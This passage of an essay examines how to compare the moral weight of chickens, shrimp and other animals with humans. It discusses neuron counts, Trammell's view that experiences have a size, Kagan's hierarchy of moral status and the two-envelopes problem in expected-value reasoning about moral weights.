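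People who favour neuron counts sometimes say that the counts match our intuitions. The blogger Scott Alexander notes that cows have about six times as many cortical neurons as chickens, and that most people think of a cow as about ten times as valuable. The surveys behind such claims are small. One in Belgium had 100 respondents, and its author wants larger ones covering both experts and the public. But even a very large survey would show only what people think an animal is worth. Their answers depend on the animal's size, how clever it seems and whether they eat it, and no respondent has any special knowledge of what a chicken feels. If the answers match neuron counts, that may be because people are judging intelligence.

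Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one factor among several. Laing complained that Rethink Priorities then hardly used them, and he suspected they got less than 5% of the weight. The 2023 neuron model actually got one-ninth, but he is right that it had little effect on the medians. Fischer replied that a much larger share wouldn't change the results greatly. That is true, but it follows from how averages are calculated and is not evidence about chickens. If half the weight went to a model that gave chickens 0.40 and half to the neuron ratio of 0.0026, the ordinary average would be 0.20. The geometric average, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, would be 0.03.

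### From equal weights to one in a million

Weight doesn't have to rise in direct proportion to neurons. A more general formula divides the animal's neurons by a human's and raises the result to some power:

weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)^power

With a power of 1, an animal with twice as many neurons counts twice as much. With a power of 0.5, it needs four times as many to count twice as much. With a power of 0, neurons make no difference and every animal has the same weight as a human. The counts above give these results:

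| Power | Pig | Chicken | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.0026 | 0.000001 |

One person counts for as much as 390 chickens if the power is 1, 20 if it is 0.5, and 3 if it is 0.188. For shrimp, the corresponding numbers are 860,000, about 900 and 13. Uncertainty about the neuron counts matters much less. If shrimp had ten times as many neurons as the table assumes, their weight at a power of 0.188 would rise by only about half.

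The figure of 0.188 comes from Vasco Grilo, who writes about comparisons between species. In a comment on Brobin's critique, he found that this power comes close to reproducing the weights in Fischer's book. It gives chickens and pigs roughly the same weights as the book. The match for shrimp depends on which of the book's figures is used, since Grilo uses 0.08 and Fischer reports a mean of 0.27.

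The two methods aren't separate, so their match doesn't count as independent agreement. The book's neurophysiological model uses neuron counts, and Brobin suggests that animals may need more neurons to have more of the traits on the list. Grilo also picked the power that fitted best, and no theory of the brain predicts 0.188. He considers any power from 0 to 2 reasonable, and at 2 one person would count for about 150,000 chickens.

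### Can one pain be bigger than another?

Laing quotes an argument by Phil Trammell that would explain why larger brains might matter more even if small animals feel things just as intensely. Trammell thinks experiences have a size as well as an intensity. If you close one eye, your field of vision shrinks a little, but what you can still see looks as bright as before. Similarly, someone with two aching arms is in more pain and worse off than someone with one, even if neither arm hurts more intensely. A fly's whole experience might be something like despair, but there may be much less of that despair because the fly has less experience overall.

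If Trammell is right, the trait list leaves out something important. Even if it showed that a fly has every kind of feeling we have, at full strength, the fly's welfare range might still be tiny.

Trammell and Fischer disagree most clearly about people whose surgeons have cut the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. Both think such a patient has two separate streams of experience, one for each half of the body. Suppose the patient is put in an ice bath. Fischer thinks each stream can suffer almost as much as the whole person could before the surgery, so the bath is about 1.98 times as bad as it would be for anyone else. Trammell thinks each stream is about half the size of the original, so the bath is about 0.99 times as bad.

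Trammell's answer is easier to believe. It would be strange if a surgeon could make an ice bath nearly twice as bad for a patient by dividing the patient's brain. It would be stranger still if cutting the brain into smaller working parts kept increasing the amount of suffering it could contain, until one more cut left only cells that couldn't suffer at all.

But the ice bath suits Trammell's view because cold spreads over the skin, whereas grief doesn't seem to have an area. The pain of rejection probably depends on processes such as attention and a sense of one's standing with others, and a brain may carry these out once, however many neurons it has. Even with physical pain, if an injury takes up a small animal's whole experience, it isn't clear that the animal is better off because that experience is small. Trammell also grants that people may care less about insects simply because insects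 are unlike them.

Nobody knows how to measure the size of an experience. Neuron counts are a natural stand-in, and Trammell suspects that moral weight scales with neuron count raised to a power above 1, so that it rises faster than the number of neurons. I give his idea enough credence to think that the published figures for very small animals are probably too high. His idea makes less difference for pigs, whose brains are closer to ours in size.

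### Many levels of pain, or very bad pain?

A further objection, known as the acuity problem, dates from August 2026. We can imagine a man called Loïc who feels the slight discomfort of a room that is too warm, and agony so bad that he can think only of making it stop, but nothing in between. He can tell very few levels of pain apart, but his worst pain is as bad as anyone's. Another creature might distinguish thousands of levels, all milder than a pinprick. The number of levels an animal can tell apart is its acuity, but its welfare range depends on the intensity of the worst one.

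Most of the evidence about animals concerns acuity. A goldfish that weighs a stronger shock against greater hunger shows that it can rank several bad things, but not how bad the worst of them feels.

Evolution could have produced fine-grained rankings of pains in either of two ways. Suppose an ant has only two levels of pain, with mild hunger and the fear of drowning at level one and starvation at level two. The ant may then risk drowning for a leaf when it is only a little hungry. Natural selection could fix this by adding a level between the two for the fear of drowning, or by moving the fear of drowning up to level two and starvation up to a new level three. Both changes help the ant choose better, but only the second makes its worst pain worse.

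There are some reasons to expect acuity and intensity to go together. An animal in agony over hunger may forget to drink, so a simple animal might do better with milder pain. But if the animal is about to starve, it should probably ignore everything else, and too much pain may be safer than too little. More intense feelings might also use more energy, though nobody has shown that they do. One chapter in Fischer's book accepts that finer discrimination needn't bring more intense experience.

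This objection leaves open whether the weights are too high or too low. A shrimp might have two levels of pain and find the upper one unbearable, or it might never feel anything worse than an itch. The same doubt applies to neuron counts, because extra neurons could let an animal make finer distinctions without changing how bad its worst pain is. I think this is the most serious complaint about method, because better data on traits wouldn't answer it. Researchers would need evidence about the link between what an animal can distinguish and how bad its worst moments are, and so far they have mostly had to assume one.

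### What would "half as intense" mean?

A person's choices can give some meaning to the claim that one of her pains is half as bad as another. If she would accept up to two hours of a toothache to avoid one hour of a burn, the toothache is, for her, about half as bad per hour. A hen's choices could in principle rank her own pains in the same way. But nobody has felt both a hen's burn and a person's, so no choice would settle how the two compare.

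One response is that felt intensity is real whether or not we can measure it, just as water was hotter on some days than on others before anyone had a thermometer. Another is that the intensity of a pain is just how much it crowds out everything else in the animal's mind. On that view, a hen's worst pain is as intense as ours if it crowds out everything else for her.

The philosopher Tatjana Višak reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In her book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, which Faria (2024) reviews under the same title, she argues that a happy mouse can be just as well off at a given moment as a happy human. Her reasoning is that pleasure evolved to help animals choose among their options. Since it does the same job in mice and people, she thinks both probably have the same capacity for it. She doesn't infer that their whole lives contain equal welfare, because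 she thinks a longer life has room for more.

But pleasure could serve this purpose at almost any intensity. A mouse that likes cheese more than straw would make the same choice if both pleasures were ten times weaker. So the argument gives no reason to expect a smaller capacity in mice, but it doesn't establish an equal one. Faria, who finds much of the book convincing, also thinks it needed to say more about intensity. Pain sensitivity varies a good deal even among humans, and some research suggests that animals with more complex emotions have a wider range.

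Heather Browning, a philosopher who works on animal welfare, treats the difficulty as a problem of evidence in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023). Suppose two animals show different levels of a stress hormone. One may be suffering more, or it may produce more of the hormone for the same suffering. We can't tell which from the measurement alone. We get around this by assuming that similar animals have similar links between what they feel and what we can measure. That assumption is reasonable for two hens, less so for a hen and a pig, and very shaky for a person and a shrimp.

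The same gap exists between two people. I can't feel your headache, and you might complain less readily than I do. Yet hardly anyone concludes there is no fact about whether a child with a broken leg is in more pain than an adult with an itch. A sceptic who says that comparisons between species are meaningless therefore needs to explain why comparisons between people aren't. The best explanation is probably that people are much more like each other than like other animals, but likeness comes in degrees, and pigs are like us in many of the ways that seem to matter for pain.

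I suspect there is no fact about whether a chicken's welfare range is 0.33 or 0.35 of a human's. There could still be a fact about whether it is closer to a third or to a millionth, just as some men are clearly bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins.

There doesn't seem to be a neutral starting point for estimating moral weights. A commenter on Laing's critique argued that someone who knows nothing about animals should begin by giving each individual equal weight, because individuals are what have experiences. Another replied that such a person could just as well begin by giving each neuron or cell equal weight. Equal weight for individuals favours shrimp by a factor of nearly a million compared with equal weight for neurons, so we can't call either the cautious choice.

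### Refusing to give a number

An analysis that leaves out hens because their moral weight is uncertain reaches the same result as one that gives them a weight of zero, which is one of the few values that almost nobody in this debate would defend. Governments mostly leave animals out already. Budolfson (2019), in *Quantifying Animal Well-being and Overcoming the Challenges of Interspecies Comparisons*, observes that large policy analyses commonly quantify human welfare but almost never include animal welfare. He blames this partly on prejudice and partly on the lack of a common scale.

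A donor's choices also imply a weight. Suppose, with invented prices, that $100 can either avert one DALY or give 200 hens a year outside cages. Under the assumptions Rethink Priorities used to illustrate a cage-free reform, each hen gains 0.25 DALYs multiplied by her welfare range. A donor who gives the $100 to people because she thinks it does more good must believe that the 200 hens gain less than one DALY in total. This implies that a hen's weight is below 0.02, even if the donor has never thought of that number. If she gives to people because she feels a special duty to them, or because she trusts the evidence for that charity more, her choice doesn't imply a particular weight.

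A donor can still decline to pick an exact weight. Freeing ten hens from cages for a year does as much good as averting one DALY if a hen's weight is 0.40, as in Fischer's book. If the weight is 0.0026, as the neuron ratio implies, it takes about 1,560 hens. So if a campaign frees more than 1,560 hens for a year for what it costs to avert a DALY, it is the better choice at either weight, and if it frees fewer than ten, averting the DALY is better. Between those numbers, the donor has to decide which weight she finds more believable.

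## Could human welfare simply count for more?

Someone can accept that a chicken's worst pain is about a third as intense as a person's and still rank people far above chickens. The 0.33 is a moral weight only if hedonism and unitarianism are both true, and many philosophers deny one or the other. Some people also think people may favor other people for the same sort of reason that parents may favor their own children.

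### Friendship, knowledge and Tortured Tim

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to have friends, not just feel as if they do. This fits an objective list theory of welfare, on which friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy are good for a person beyond any pleasure they bring. Chickens have few or none of these goods, so on this theory the gap between humans and chickens should be wider than hedonism implies.

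Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* tries to work out how much wider, using a man called Tortured Tim. Tim is in extraordinary physical agony, but he has friends, love, knowledge and useful skills. Suppose that pleasure and pain alone can take a person anywhere from −50 to 50, a range of 100. The argument then has three steps:

1. Tim's pain puts him at −50. If he is still below zero overall, his other goods must be worth less than 50. Adding them to the human range brings it to less than 150.
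2. Torture may have robbed Tim of some goods, such as autonomy. If it took half of them, the full set could be worth up to 100, and the range could be up to 200.
3. There may also be bad things besides pain, such as being violated or betrayed. If these mirror the goods, human welfare runs from −150 to 150, three times the original range.

If chickens have none of these other goods and bads, their weight falls to a third, from 0.33 to 0.11. To be cautious, Rethink Priorities allows for a tenfold difference, which would lower the weight from 0.33 to 0.033. The weight falls less if chickens have some of the goods. In one of Rethink Priorities' examples, the human range grows from 50 to 74 and the chicken range from 10 to 12, so the human-to-chicken ratio rises only from 5 to a little over 6.

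The weakest step is the assumption that torture leaves half the goods intact. If it leaves a share *s* of their value, the same reasoning allows the human range to grow by a factor of up to 1 + 1/*s*. The limit is 3 if half the value survives, 11 if a tenth does and 101 if a hundredth does. The tenfold allowance is therefore enough even if agony destroys almost nine-tenths of the value of the other goods. A man being tortured still has his friends and his knowledge, but very little of their value may survive if it lies in enjoying his friends' company or using what he knows.

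People also disagree about whether Tim is below zero. One critic thought Tim's life might be going well even if he had frostbite on a polar expedition, provided he was with his oldest friends, keeping a promise to his grandfather and calling the woman he plans to marry. Fischer, who wrote the argument, says some committed objective list theorists take the same view of a man being tortured. He suspects they are confusing a meaningful life with one that is good for the person living it. Accepting their view need not change the result much. If half of Tim's goods survive and lift him as far above zero as the pain alone would put him below it, the human range grows fivefold.

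A similar calculation using the experience machine points in the opposite direction. Suppose the machine offers Sarah bliss at 50, her ordinary life contains pleasure worth only 5, and she would still be better off staying out. The other goods in her life must then be worth more than 45. If an ordinary life contains half of all the goods a human could have, the human range is at least 2.8 times as wide as the hedonist's, and if it contains only a tenth, at least 10 times as wide. Some of the reluctance to plug in probably comes from distrust of the machine or attachment to one's current life, so 45 may be too high. Still, a person with strong feelings about the machine could reasonably treat tenfold as a best guess rather than a cautious limit.

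### What if pain is only 1% of welfare?

Accepting the judgement about Tim comes close to assuming that pain is a large part of human welfare, although this isn't an explicit premise of the argument. Someone who thinks pleasure and pain make up 1% of the range of human welfare will say that Tim is doing fine.

On that view a chicken's weight falls a hundredfold, to 0.0033, provided that chickens have none of the other goods. But human welfare would then run from −5,000 to 5,000 on the scale used above, and a person in the worst possible agony who kept all her other goods would be at 4,900, almost as well off as anyone can be. This is hard to reconcile with what people in pain say they would choose. Patients with chronic musculoskeletal pain have said they would accept a one-in-five chance of death for a cure, which implies that the pain takes away at least a fifth of the value of their lives.

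A defender of the 1% view can answer that chronic pain harms people mostly indirectly, by taking away their hobbies, their work and sometimes their friends. That may well be right, but pain may also harm a hen indirectly, since a hen with a broken keel has trouble perching and moving about, which is much of what she wants to do.

Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy when it became Coefficient Giving, is the most influential doubter of hedonism in this debate, because his organisation funds both human and animal causes. He has said that "hedonism doesn't seem very compelling to me", and that the most plausible arguments for it end up as arguments for prioritising farm animals. If his organisation came to put more weight on hedonism, he said, it should therefore do more for farm animals, not for human mental health. He didn't estimate in either remark how much of welfare consists of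 pleasure and pain, so his doubts are compatible with a threefold or a hundredfold discount. He has also conceded that his account of what he is trying to maximise is under-theorised.

A wider human welfare range also matters more in some comparisons than in others. It doesn't make a toothache hurt more, so if a donor is choosing between relieving a person's pain and relieving a hen's, the friendships the person could have are mostly irrelevant. They count in full when the human benefit is an extra year of life, because that year brings friends, projects and knowledge.

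Not every alternative to hedonism favours humans. According to *Welfare and moral weights*, a series of posts on comparisons between species, many animals may have simple versions of the kinds of welfare that people tend to think require language or self-awareness. The caged hen's frustrated wish to nest may be one example. Some philosophers hold that a creature's life goes well when it develops the abilities normal for its kind. On that view, a thriving hen might be as well off by the standard for hens as a thriving person is by the standard for humans. If so, replacing hedonism with this view would raise the hen's weight above 0.33.

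### Kagan's hierarchy

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, makes the fullest case against unitarianism in his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, more or less*. His paper *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* starts from the idea that the features that make a being matter at all, such as its capacities for feeling and for pursuing goals, come in degrees. We should expect beings with more of these features to matter more, unless there is some reason they don't. People have more of them than pigs do, and pigs have more than fish, so on this view the same pain is worse in a person than in a pig, and worse in a pig than in a fish.

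In the simplest version of the view, status multiplies welfare, but Kagan doesn't give a figure for any animal. He expects about half a dozen levels of status, since people couldn't reliably sort animals into many more. He tentatively puts apes, dolphins and squid just below persons, followed by dogs, pigs and parrots, then rabbits and cows, then fish, reptiles and most birds (which would include chickens), and finally insects.

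Kagan's main argument is about fairness. Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Even a contented mouse has far less welfare than most people, so if mice had the same moral status as us, fairness would seem to require huge efforts on their behalf. Kagan finds this absurd, and he would rather give up equal status than the idea that the worse off have a stronger claim to help.

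Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, call this argument highly compelling but think a unitarian can resist it. Suppose $10 buys either cheese that raises a mouse's welfare from 2 to 3 or a malaria net that raises a person's from 40 to 50 (the numbers are invented). Even if we count the mouse's gain three times over because it is so badly off, the person's gain of 10 is still much larger than the mouse's 3. We also know little about how to improve a wild mouse's life, and the cheese might do harm by disturbing its habitat. Brouwer and van der Deijl admit that this reply may not work against the view that everyone should have *enough* welfare, since a mouse might never reach the threshold. They also find it odd that Kagan complains of excessive demands, because his first book defended a far more demanding morality than most people accept.

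The fairness argument fails against utilitarians such as Singer, who give no extra weight to the worse off. Kagan's more direct appeal to them is a case in which a person and an animal both need help and have exactly the same amount of welfare at stake. He is inclined to think it better to help the person. Many readers will agree, but it is hard to imagine the stakes as equal when people in real life nearly always have more to lose. Most people who make this judgement also eat animals, which leaves it open to the doubts Huemer raised about Caplan's. Kagan could correct for this by raising his estimates of animals' status, but he would have to rely on the same suspect intuitions to decide by how much.

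His case about rights is stronger. In one example, Tom is stranded on a desert island and will starve unless he kills a fish. If fish had the same right to life as people, Tom would have to starve, just as he would if the only food on the island were another castaway. Hardly anyone believes he must starve rather than kill the fish. So people who base morality on rights have good reason to let the strength of those rights vary. But this conclusion about when we may kill doesn't imply that a fish's pain matters less than an equal pain in Tom.

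### Does the same ability count twice?

A person's capacity for friendship, art and long-term plans already gives her more welfare to lose than a mouse has. On Kagan's view, the same capacities also raise her status, which makes each unit of that welfare count for more. Brouwer and van der Deijl think it is unfair to count the capacities a second time when they already affect how much welfare is at stake, and that the capacities are irrelevant when they don't. To illustrate the second case, they imagine a villain who forces you to choose whether a person or an animal will suffer a fixed amount of pain, which either would forget immediately afterwards. The person's ability to appreciate fine art doesn't seem relevant to that choice.

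Kagan can reply that he thinks who suffers is a separate question from how much they suffer, and that sophisticated agency bears on both, so he is not making an arithmetic mistake. That is coherent, but he still needs a separate reason for the second discount, which is based on who suffers.

Kagan's reason may be his view that any being with preferences it acts on matters morally, even if it feels nothing. If agency alone can make a being matter, it would be natural for beings with more agency to matter more. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that Kagan defines preferences by behaviour, which would give a thermostat a crude preference about the temperature. Kagan told them he could require more complex behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can set the required level in a principled way. If only beings with feelings matter, as most writers on animals believe, it is much less obvious why a burn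 should matter more when the victim is better at planning.

### People with lesser capacities

Views that tie status to mental capacities face the problem behind the argument from marginal cases, which is that some humans lack those capacities. Kagan accepts that people with the most severe cognitive impairments have a lower status than other people, and says most of us will find this hard to accept. He softens this conclusion with an idea he calls modal personhood. He thinks a severely impaired woman has a higher status than a pig with the same abilities because she, unlike the pig, could have been a person if her brain had developed differently. By "person" he means a being with advanced abilities to reason and plan.

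In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) suggests that most people already hold this view, so Singer is wrong to call them speciesists. The view fits the intuition that a disabled person has a better claim than a pig to a pill for intelligence, though that intuition is about who has suffered a loss, not whose pain is worse. What might have happened to someone has little to do with what she can feel or do. Several philosophers, including Singer and Jeff McMahan, published criticisms, and Kagan himself was not confident that anyone could defend the view adequately.

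Ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, so the theory could imply that some count for more than others. Kagan answers that moral rules must suit the limited people who use them. We are bad at measuring one another's minds, and rules with many grades of status would lead to constant mistakes, so the best rules would put all ordinary adults on one level. He adds that they might put most impaired people there too. This answer avoids ranking people only because ranking them would be impractical, but most of us think they would be equals even if we could measure their minds perfectly.

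The theory also implies that if aliens were as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, their pains would count for more than equal human pains. Kagan accepts this possibility, which he calls humbling.

Rethink Priorities concludes that hierarchy is "very hard to defend" and points to the critical reviews of Kagan's book, but this conclusion is somewhat stronger than the reviews justify. Brouwer and van der Deijl reject his main arguments but conclude only that status *may* not be hierarchical. The dispute also matters less for factory farming than one might expect, since Kagan too condemns our present treatment of animals. Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, argues that the choice between the two views has little practical relevance. That is true of whether to keep hens in cages, but less so of how many hens a donor should be willing to help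 instead of one child, which depends directly on the size of the discount.

### Taking our own side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans without claiming that they have any superior quality. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, he argues that things matter to somebody, and that human beings matter especially to us because we are human. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which humans could matter more. He also thinks this preference differs from racism, because "She's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own, while racists usually feel they must back up their preference with claims that the other group is stupid or dangerous, which turn out to be false.

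Williams imagines wise, well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would go better if they took control of us. He thinks it would be fair to ask a human who agreed with their reasoning and helped them which side she was on. The example is somewhat persuasive. But people have asked the same question on behalf of tribes and races, often with complete sincerity, and a loyalty isn't good just because the people who feel it need no further argument for it.

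The analogy with family is more helpful because we know roughly what family loyalty can justify. A mother may save her own child from a fire before two strangers' children, but she may not break a stranger's arm to get her child a treat. If loyalty to our species works the same way, it gives people a reason to help humans first, but not a good reason to hurt animals for cheaper food. It might therefore justify donating to a malaria charity instead of a cage-free campaign, but it does very little to justify keeping hens in cages.

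The analogy is also weak because the mother's duty comes from a shared life with her child, and a donor in London shares no such life with a family in Malawi. Effective altruists already ask that donor to set aside her closer ties to other Londoners, so they would have to explain why she should still favour her own species. Loyalty doesn't change how bad suffering is, either. The mother knows that the other children's burns are just as terrible, so an estimate of how much a chicken's pain matters shouldn't include a factor for loyalty.

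### What remains of a chicken

The two discounts can be combined. Start with the 2023 median for chickens, 0.33. Divide by ten for friendship, knowledge and the other goods that chickens may lack, and the weight is 0.033. Divide by a hundred for lower status, and it is 0.00033. One person then counts for as much as about 3,000 chickens, where the original figure gave three. Smaller or larger discounts give the following weights:

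| Discount for other goods | Equal status | Tenfold status discount | Hundredfold status discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hedonism) | 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| Threefold | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| Tenfold | 0.033 | 0.0033 | 0.00033 |
| Hundredfold (pain is 1% of welfare) | 0.0033 | 0.00033 | 0.000033 |

At a weight of 0.00033, a chicken counts for about an eighth as much as she would if we weighted animals by their number of neurons. Under Rethink Priorities' illustrative assumptions about cage-free reform, keeping about 12,000 hens out of cages for a year would do as much good as one extra year of healthy human life, compared with 12 hens at the original weight. Whether the lower weight favours human charities depends on how many hens a dollar can help. Around 18 billion chickens are alive at any time, and at this weight they would together count for as much as 6 million people, so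 they would not be negligible.

The hundredfold discount for status is also much harder to justify than the tenfold discount for other goods. Tim and Sarah at least give a rough idea of how much friendship and knowledge might add to a human life, but nobody has offered a comparable argument for a hundredfold discount. Kagan's first example of a scale with many levels runs from 1 down to 0.1, which is only a tenfold range.

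## Does the answer depend on the unit of measurement?

Expected values work well for bets on money, but with moral weights they can give opposite answers depending on whether the unit is a human or a chicken. An expected value is an average that weights each figure by how likely it seems to be right. Someone who can't decide whether a chicken counts for 0.33 or 0.00033 of a human might use one to combine the two figures.

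### Two elephants and a human

Brian Tomasik, who publishes essays on the website Reducing Suffering, imagines that two elephants and one human are about to feel the same temporary pain. You can spare the human or both elephants, but not all three. You think it equally likely that every animal counts the same and that moral weight is proportional to brain size. In the example, an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. (That figure is outdated and far too low, but Tomasik kept it so that his sums would still work.)

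We can first measure value in human units, so that sparing the human is worth 1. If all animals count the same, sparing the two elephants is worth 2. If brain size sets the weight, each elephant counts as a quarter of a human, so sparing both is worth 0.5. The average is 1.25, which is more than 1, so helping the elephants is the better choice.

We can instead measure everything in pairs of elephants. If all animals count the same, the human is worth half a pair. If brain size sets the weight, the human is worth two pairs. The average is again 1.25, so you should help the human. The animals and the odds haven't changed, but each choice looks 25% better than the other when the other is the unit.

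The "two envelopes problem" is named after a puzzle about money. One envelope holds twice as much as the other, and you pick one without looking. The other holds either half or double your amount, which averages 1.25 times as much, so it seems you should swap, and then, by the same reasoning, swap back. Suppose the envelopes hold $10 and $20. Swapping gains you $10 if you have the smaller amount and loses you $10 if you have the larger, so on average it gains nothing. The mistake is to treat "the amount in my envelope" as a fixed unit when it could be either $10 or $20. Spanos, in *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum*, also traces the paradox to a faulty definition of the two amounts.

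We can solve the envelope puzzle in dollars because a dollar is worth the same whichever envelope you hold. Nobody has an equivalent unit for humans and elephants. A commenter on Michael St. Jules's *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024) shows what happens if we invent one. Suppose sparing the human is worth $100 whether brain size matters or all animals count the same. Sparing the elephants is then worth $50 on the first theory and $200 on the second, an average of $125, so we should spare the elephants. If instead sparing the human is worth $100 on the first theory and only $1 on the second, sparing the elephants is worth $50 or $2. The human now averages $50.50 and the elephants $26, so we should spare the human. Both sets of values fit the theories, because each theory only compares elephants with humans. Neither specifies how much a human matters if it is true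 compared with how much a human matters if the other is true.

### A chicken worth a half or a thousandth

The two answers can differ by much more than in the elephant case. Suppose a chicken counts for either 0.5 or 0.001 of a human, with even odds. Measured in humans, a chicken is worth 0.2505 on average, so about four chickens match one person. Measured in chickens, a person is worth either 2 or 1,000, which averages to 501, about 125 times the first answer. A donor who can give the same relative benefit to one person or to 100 chickens should help the chickens by the first calculation and the person by the second.

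This happens because averaging some numbers and then turning the result upside down is different from turning them upside down first. The average of 2 and 4 is 3, but the average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 3/8, not 1/3. If C is the value of helping a chicken, H the value of helping a human and E means "the expected value of", then

E[C/H] × E[H/C] > 1

whenever both values are positive and we are unsure of the ratio. In this example the product is 0.2505 × 501, or about 125.5.

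The largest numbers dominate an average, and changing the unit changes which numbers are large. In humans, the 0.5 accounts for nearly the whole average. In chickens, the 1,000 does. Even unlikely possibilities can therefore have a large effect:

| Chance that the weight is 0.5 (otherwise 0.001) | Chicken's weight, counting in humans | Chicken's weight, counting in chickens |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.495 | 0.083 |
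| 50% | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.001 |

If we measure value in humans, a 1% chance of the high weight makes a chicken count six times as much as at the low weight. If we measure it in chickens instead, a 1% chance of the low weight makes a chicken count only a sixth as much as at the high weight. If there is any chance that chickens count for nothing, a person might be worth infinitely many chickens, so a person's expected value in chickens is infinite.

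Each unit also involves an assumption about whose value differs between the theories. Counting in humans assumes that a person matters equally on both theories, so a lower ratio means that chickens matter less than we thought. Counting in chickens assumes that a chicken matters equally on both, so a person must matter 500 times as much on one theory as on the other. The question is which assumption is easier to believe.

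### Karnofsky and Shulman

Holden Karnofsky used the problem in 2018 to explain why Open Philanthropy might not let animals dominate its giving. He compared a human-centric view, which gives animals no weight, with an animal-inclusive view, which gives a chicken at least 1% of a human's weight. If weights are measured relative to a human's, a 10% chance that the inclusive view is right gives chickens at least 0.1% of a human's weight, and a great deal of money would probably go to animals. If weights are measured relative to a chicken's, a 10% chance that the human-centric view is right has almost the same effect as being certain of it.

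Karnofsky found it more natural to count in humans but saw no clear principle for choosing. He suggested that the two views might be "philosophically incommensurable", meaning that no exchange rate exists between their units of value. He also pointed out that some people hold the human-centric view because they distrust explicit estimates of moral weight, and that answering them with another such estimate begs the question. These are good reasons not to let one average decide everything, and he used them to argue for dividing the money among worldviews. They aren't evidence that chickens matter little, and they are equally good reasons not to ignore animals because of a small chance that they don't count.

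Carl Shulman, the researcher who suggested the envelope comparison to Tomasik in 2013, objects more directly to Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. He thinks fixing the human value at 1 largely settled the result in advance. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an elephant matters a million times as much as a fruit fly and a 1% chance that they matter equally. With the elephant fixed at 1, the fly's expected value is about 0.01, so 100 flies match an elephant even though we are nearly sure it would take a million. With the fly fixed at 1, the elephant is worth about 990,000 flies. Even if the large difference has only a 1% chance, the elephant is still worth about 10,000 flies.

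Shulman doesn't think such large differences are far-fetched, since a reward or punishment adjusts far more connections in an elephant's brain than in a fly's. He adds that the method that favours flies over elephants would also favour thermostats over flies, and electrons over thermostats, as long as each had some small chance of mattering. He still supports increasing spending on farm animals because the work is so neglected.

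He is right that the choice of unit strongly affects the answer when species differ as much as elephants and flies. But fixing the value of the smaller animal creates the reverse problem. Tomasik considers the possibility that moral weight rises with the square of the number of neurons, or exponentially. On the steepest versions, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would outweigh all other humans combined. St. Jules notes that even a small chance that moral weight rises steeply enough with neuron count could make one whale matter more than all living people.

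Philosophers call this fanaticism, meaning that a theory we think very unlikely controls the decision because so much would be at stake if it were true. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares expected value with alternatives such as choosing the option with the highest median. A median gives the same answer in either unit. If a chicken's median weight is 0.33 of a human's, a human's median weight is about three times a chicken's, so the 2023 medians avoid the dependence on units that affects the book's means. But a median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest values are, which matters to anyone who wants to do the most good on average.

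Vasco Grilo proposed a different compromise in the comments on Shiller's *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024). He gave the neuron ratio for chickens one-twelfth of the weight and the 2023 median the rest. With a weighted arithmetic mean, a chicken counts for 0.305 of a human if we count in humans and 0.028 if we count in chickens. The weighted geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 0.223 either way. Derek Shiller, a philosopher who worked on the Moral Weight Project's response to the problem, doubted that this was right, because we can't tell from the ratio alone whether to raise one animal's value or lower the other's. The geometric mean doesn't answer that question.

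### Why count in humans?

St. Jules answers it by starting from our own pain, which we know best. Each of us knows how bad a toothache is from having one, and it wouldn't hurt any less if we learned that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion. Theories about neurons or attention are attempts to explain this pain and to work out which other animals have something like it. If a theory implies that a chicken has much less of it, we should lower our estimate for the chicken and keep our estimate for the toothache the same. He was very sceptical of such comparisons until December 2023, when he adopted this view.

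The same argument doesn't support using chicken suffering as the unit, since we know what a chicken's pain is like only by comparison with our own. Shiller agrees, saying that learning the true ratio between human and chicken suffering shouldn't make your migraine feel any better or worse.

The commenter titotal objects with a case about aliens. A human and an alien each have a friend lost in space, and only one friend can be rescued. The human thinks there is a 25% chance that the alien has a tenth as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has ten times as many, and a 50% chance that it has the same number. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, the alien's expected moral weight is 3.025 times a human's. The alien reasons the same way about humans, so each should prefer to save the other's friend, even if their own is slightly closer. Titotal thinks this must be wrong, because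 the situation is symmetrical.

A critic commenting on *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* gives a more ordinary example. Two researchers think that either bednets or deworming is twice as good as the other, but don't know which. One studies bednets, learns how good they are, and concludes that deworming is better on average. The other studies deworming and concludes the opposite. Each gives up the programme they know, although their expertise would have made them 10% more effective at it.

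The usual solution is to form an expectation beforehand. If bednets then turn out to be better than expected, that is a reason to stay with them. Lukas Finnveden points out that doing the same for moral weights would require forming an expectation of how bad pain could be, as if one had never felt any, and then judging whether human pain is worse than expected. He has never seen anyone attempt this and doubts that it makes sense. St. Jules and Shiller reply that humans and aliens can reasonably disagree because each has felt only their own kind of pain and so has different evidence.

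That reply explains the disagreement, but counting in one's own units may still give more weight to beings one knows less about. The alien's average is high only because the human knows so little about the alien. The effect is smaller for chickens, since hardly anyone thinks a chicken's pain might be ten times as bad as ours. St. Jules has the better case when we are uncertain how much chickens feel, but the alien example is a reason to distrust an average that depends mainly on a small chance of a very high weight.

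### Doubts about facts and doubts about morality

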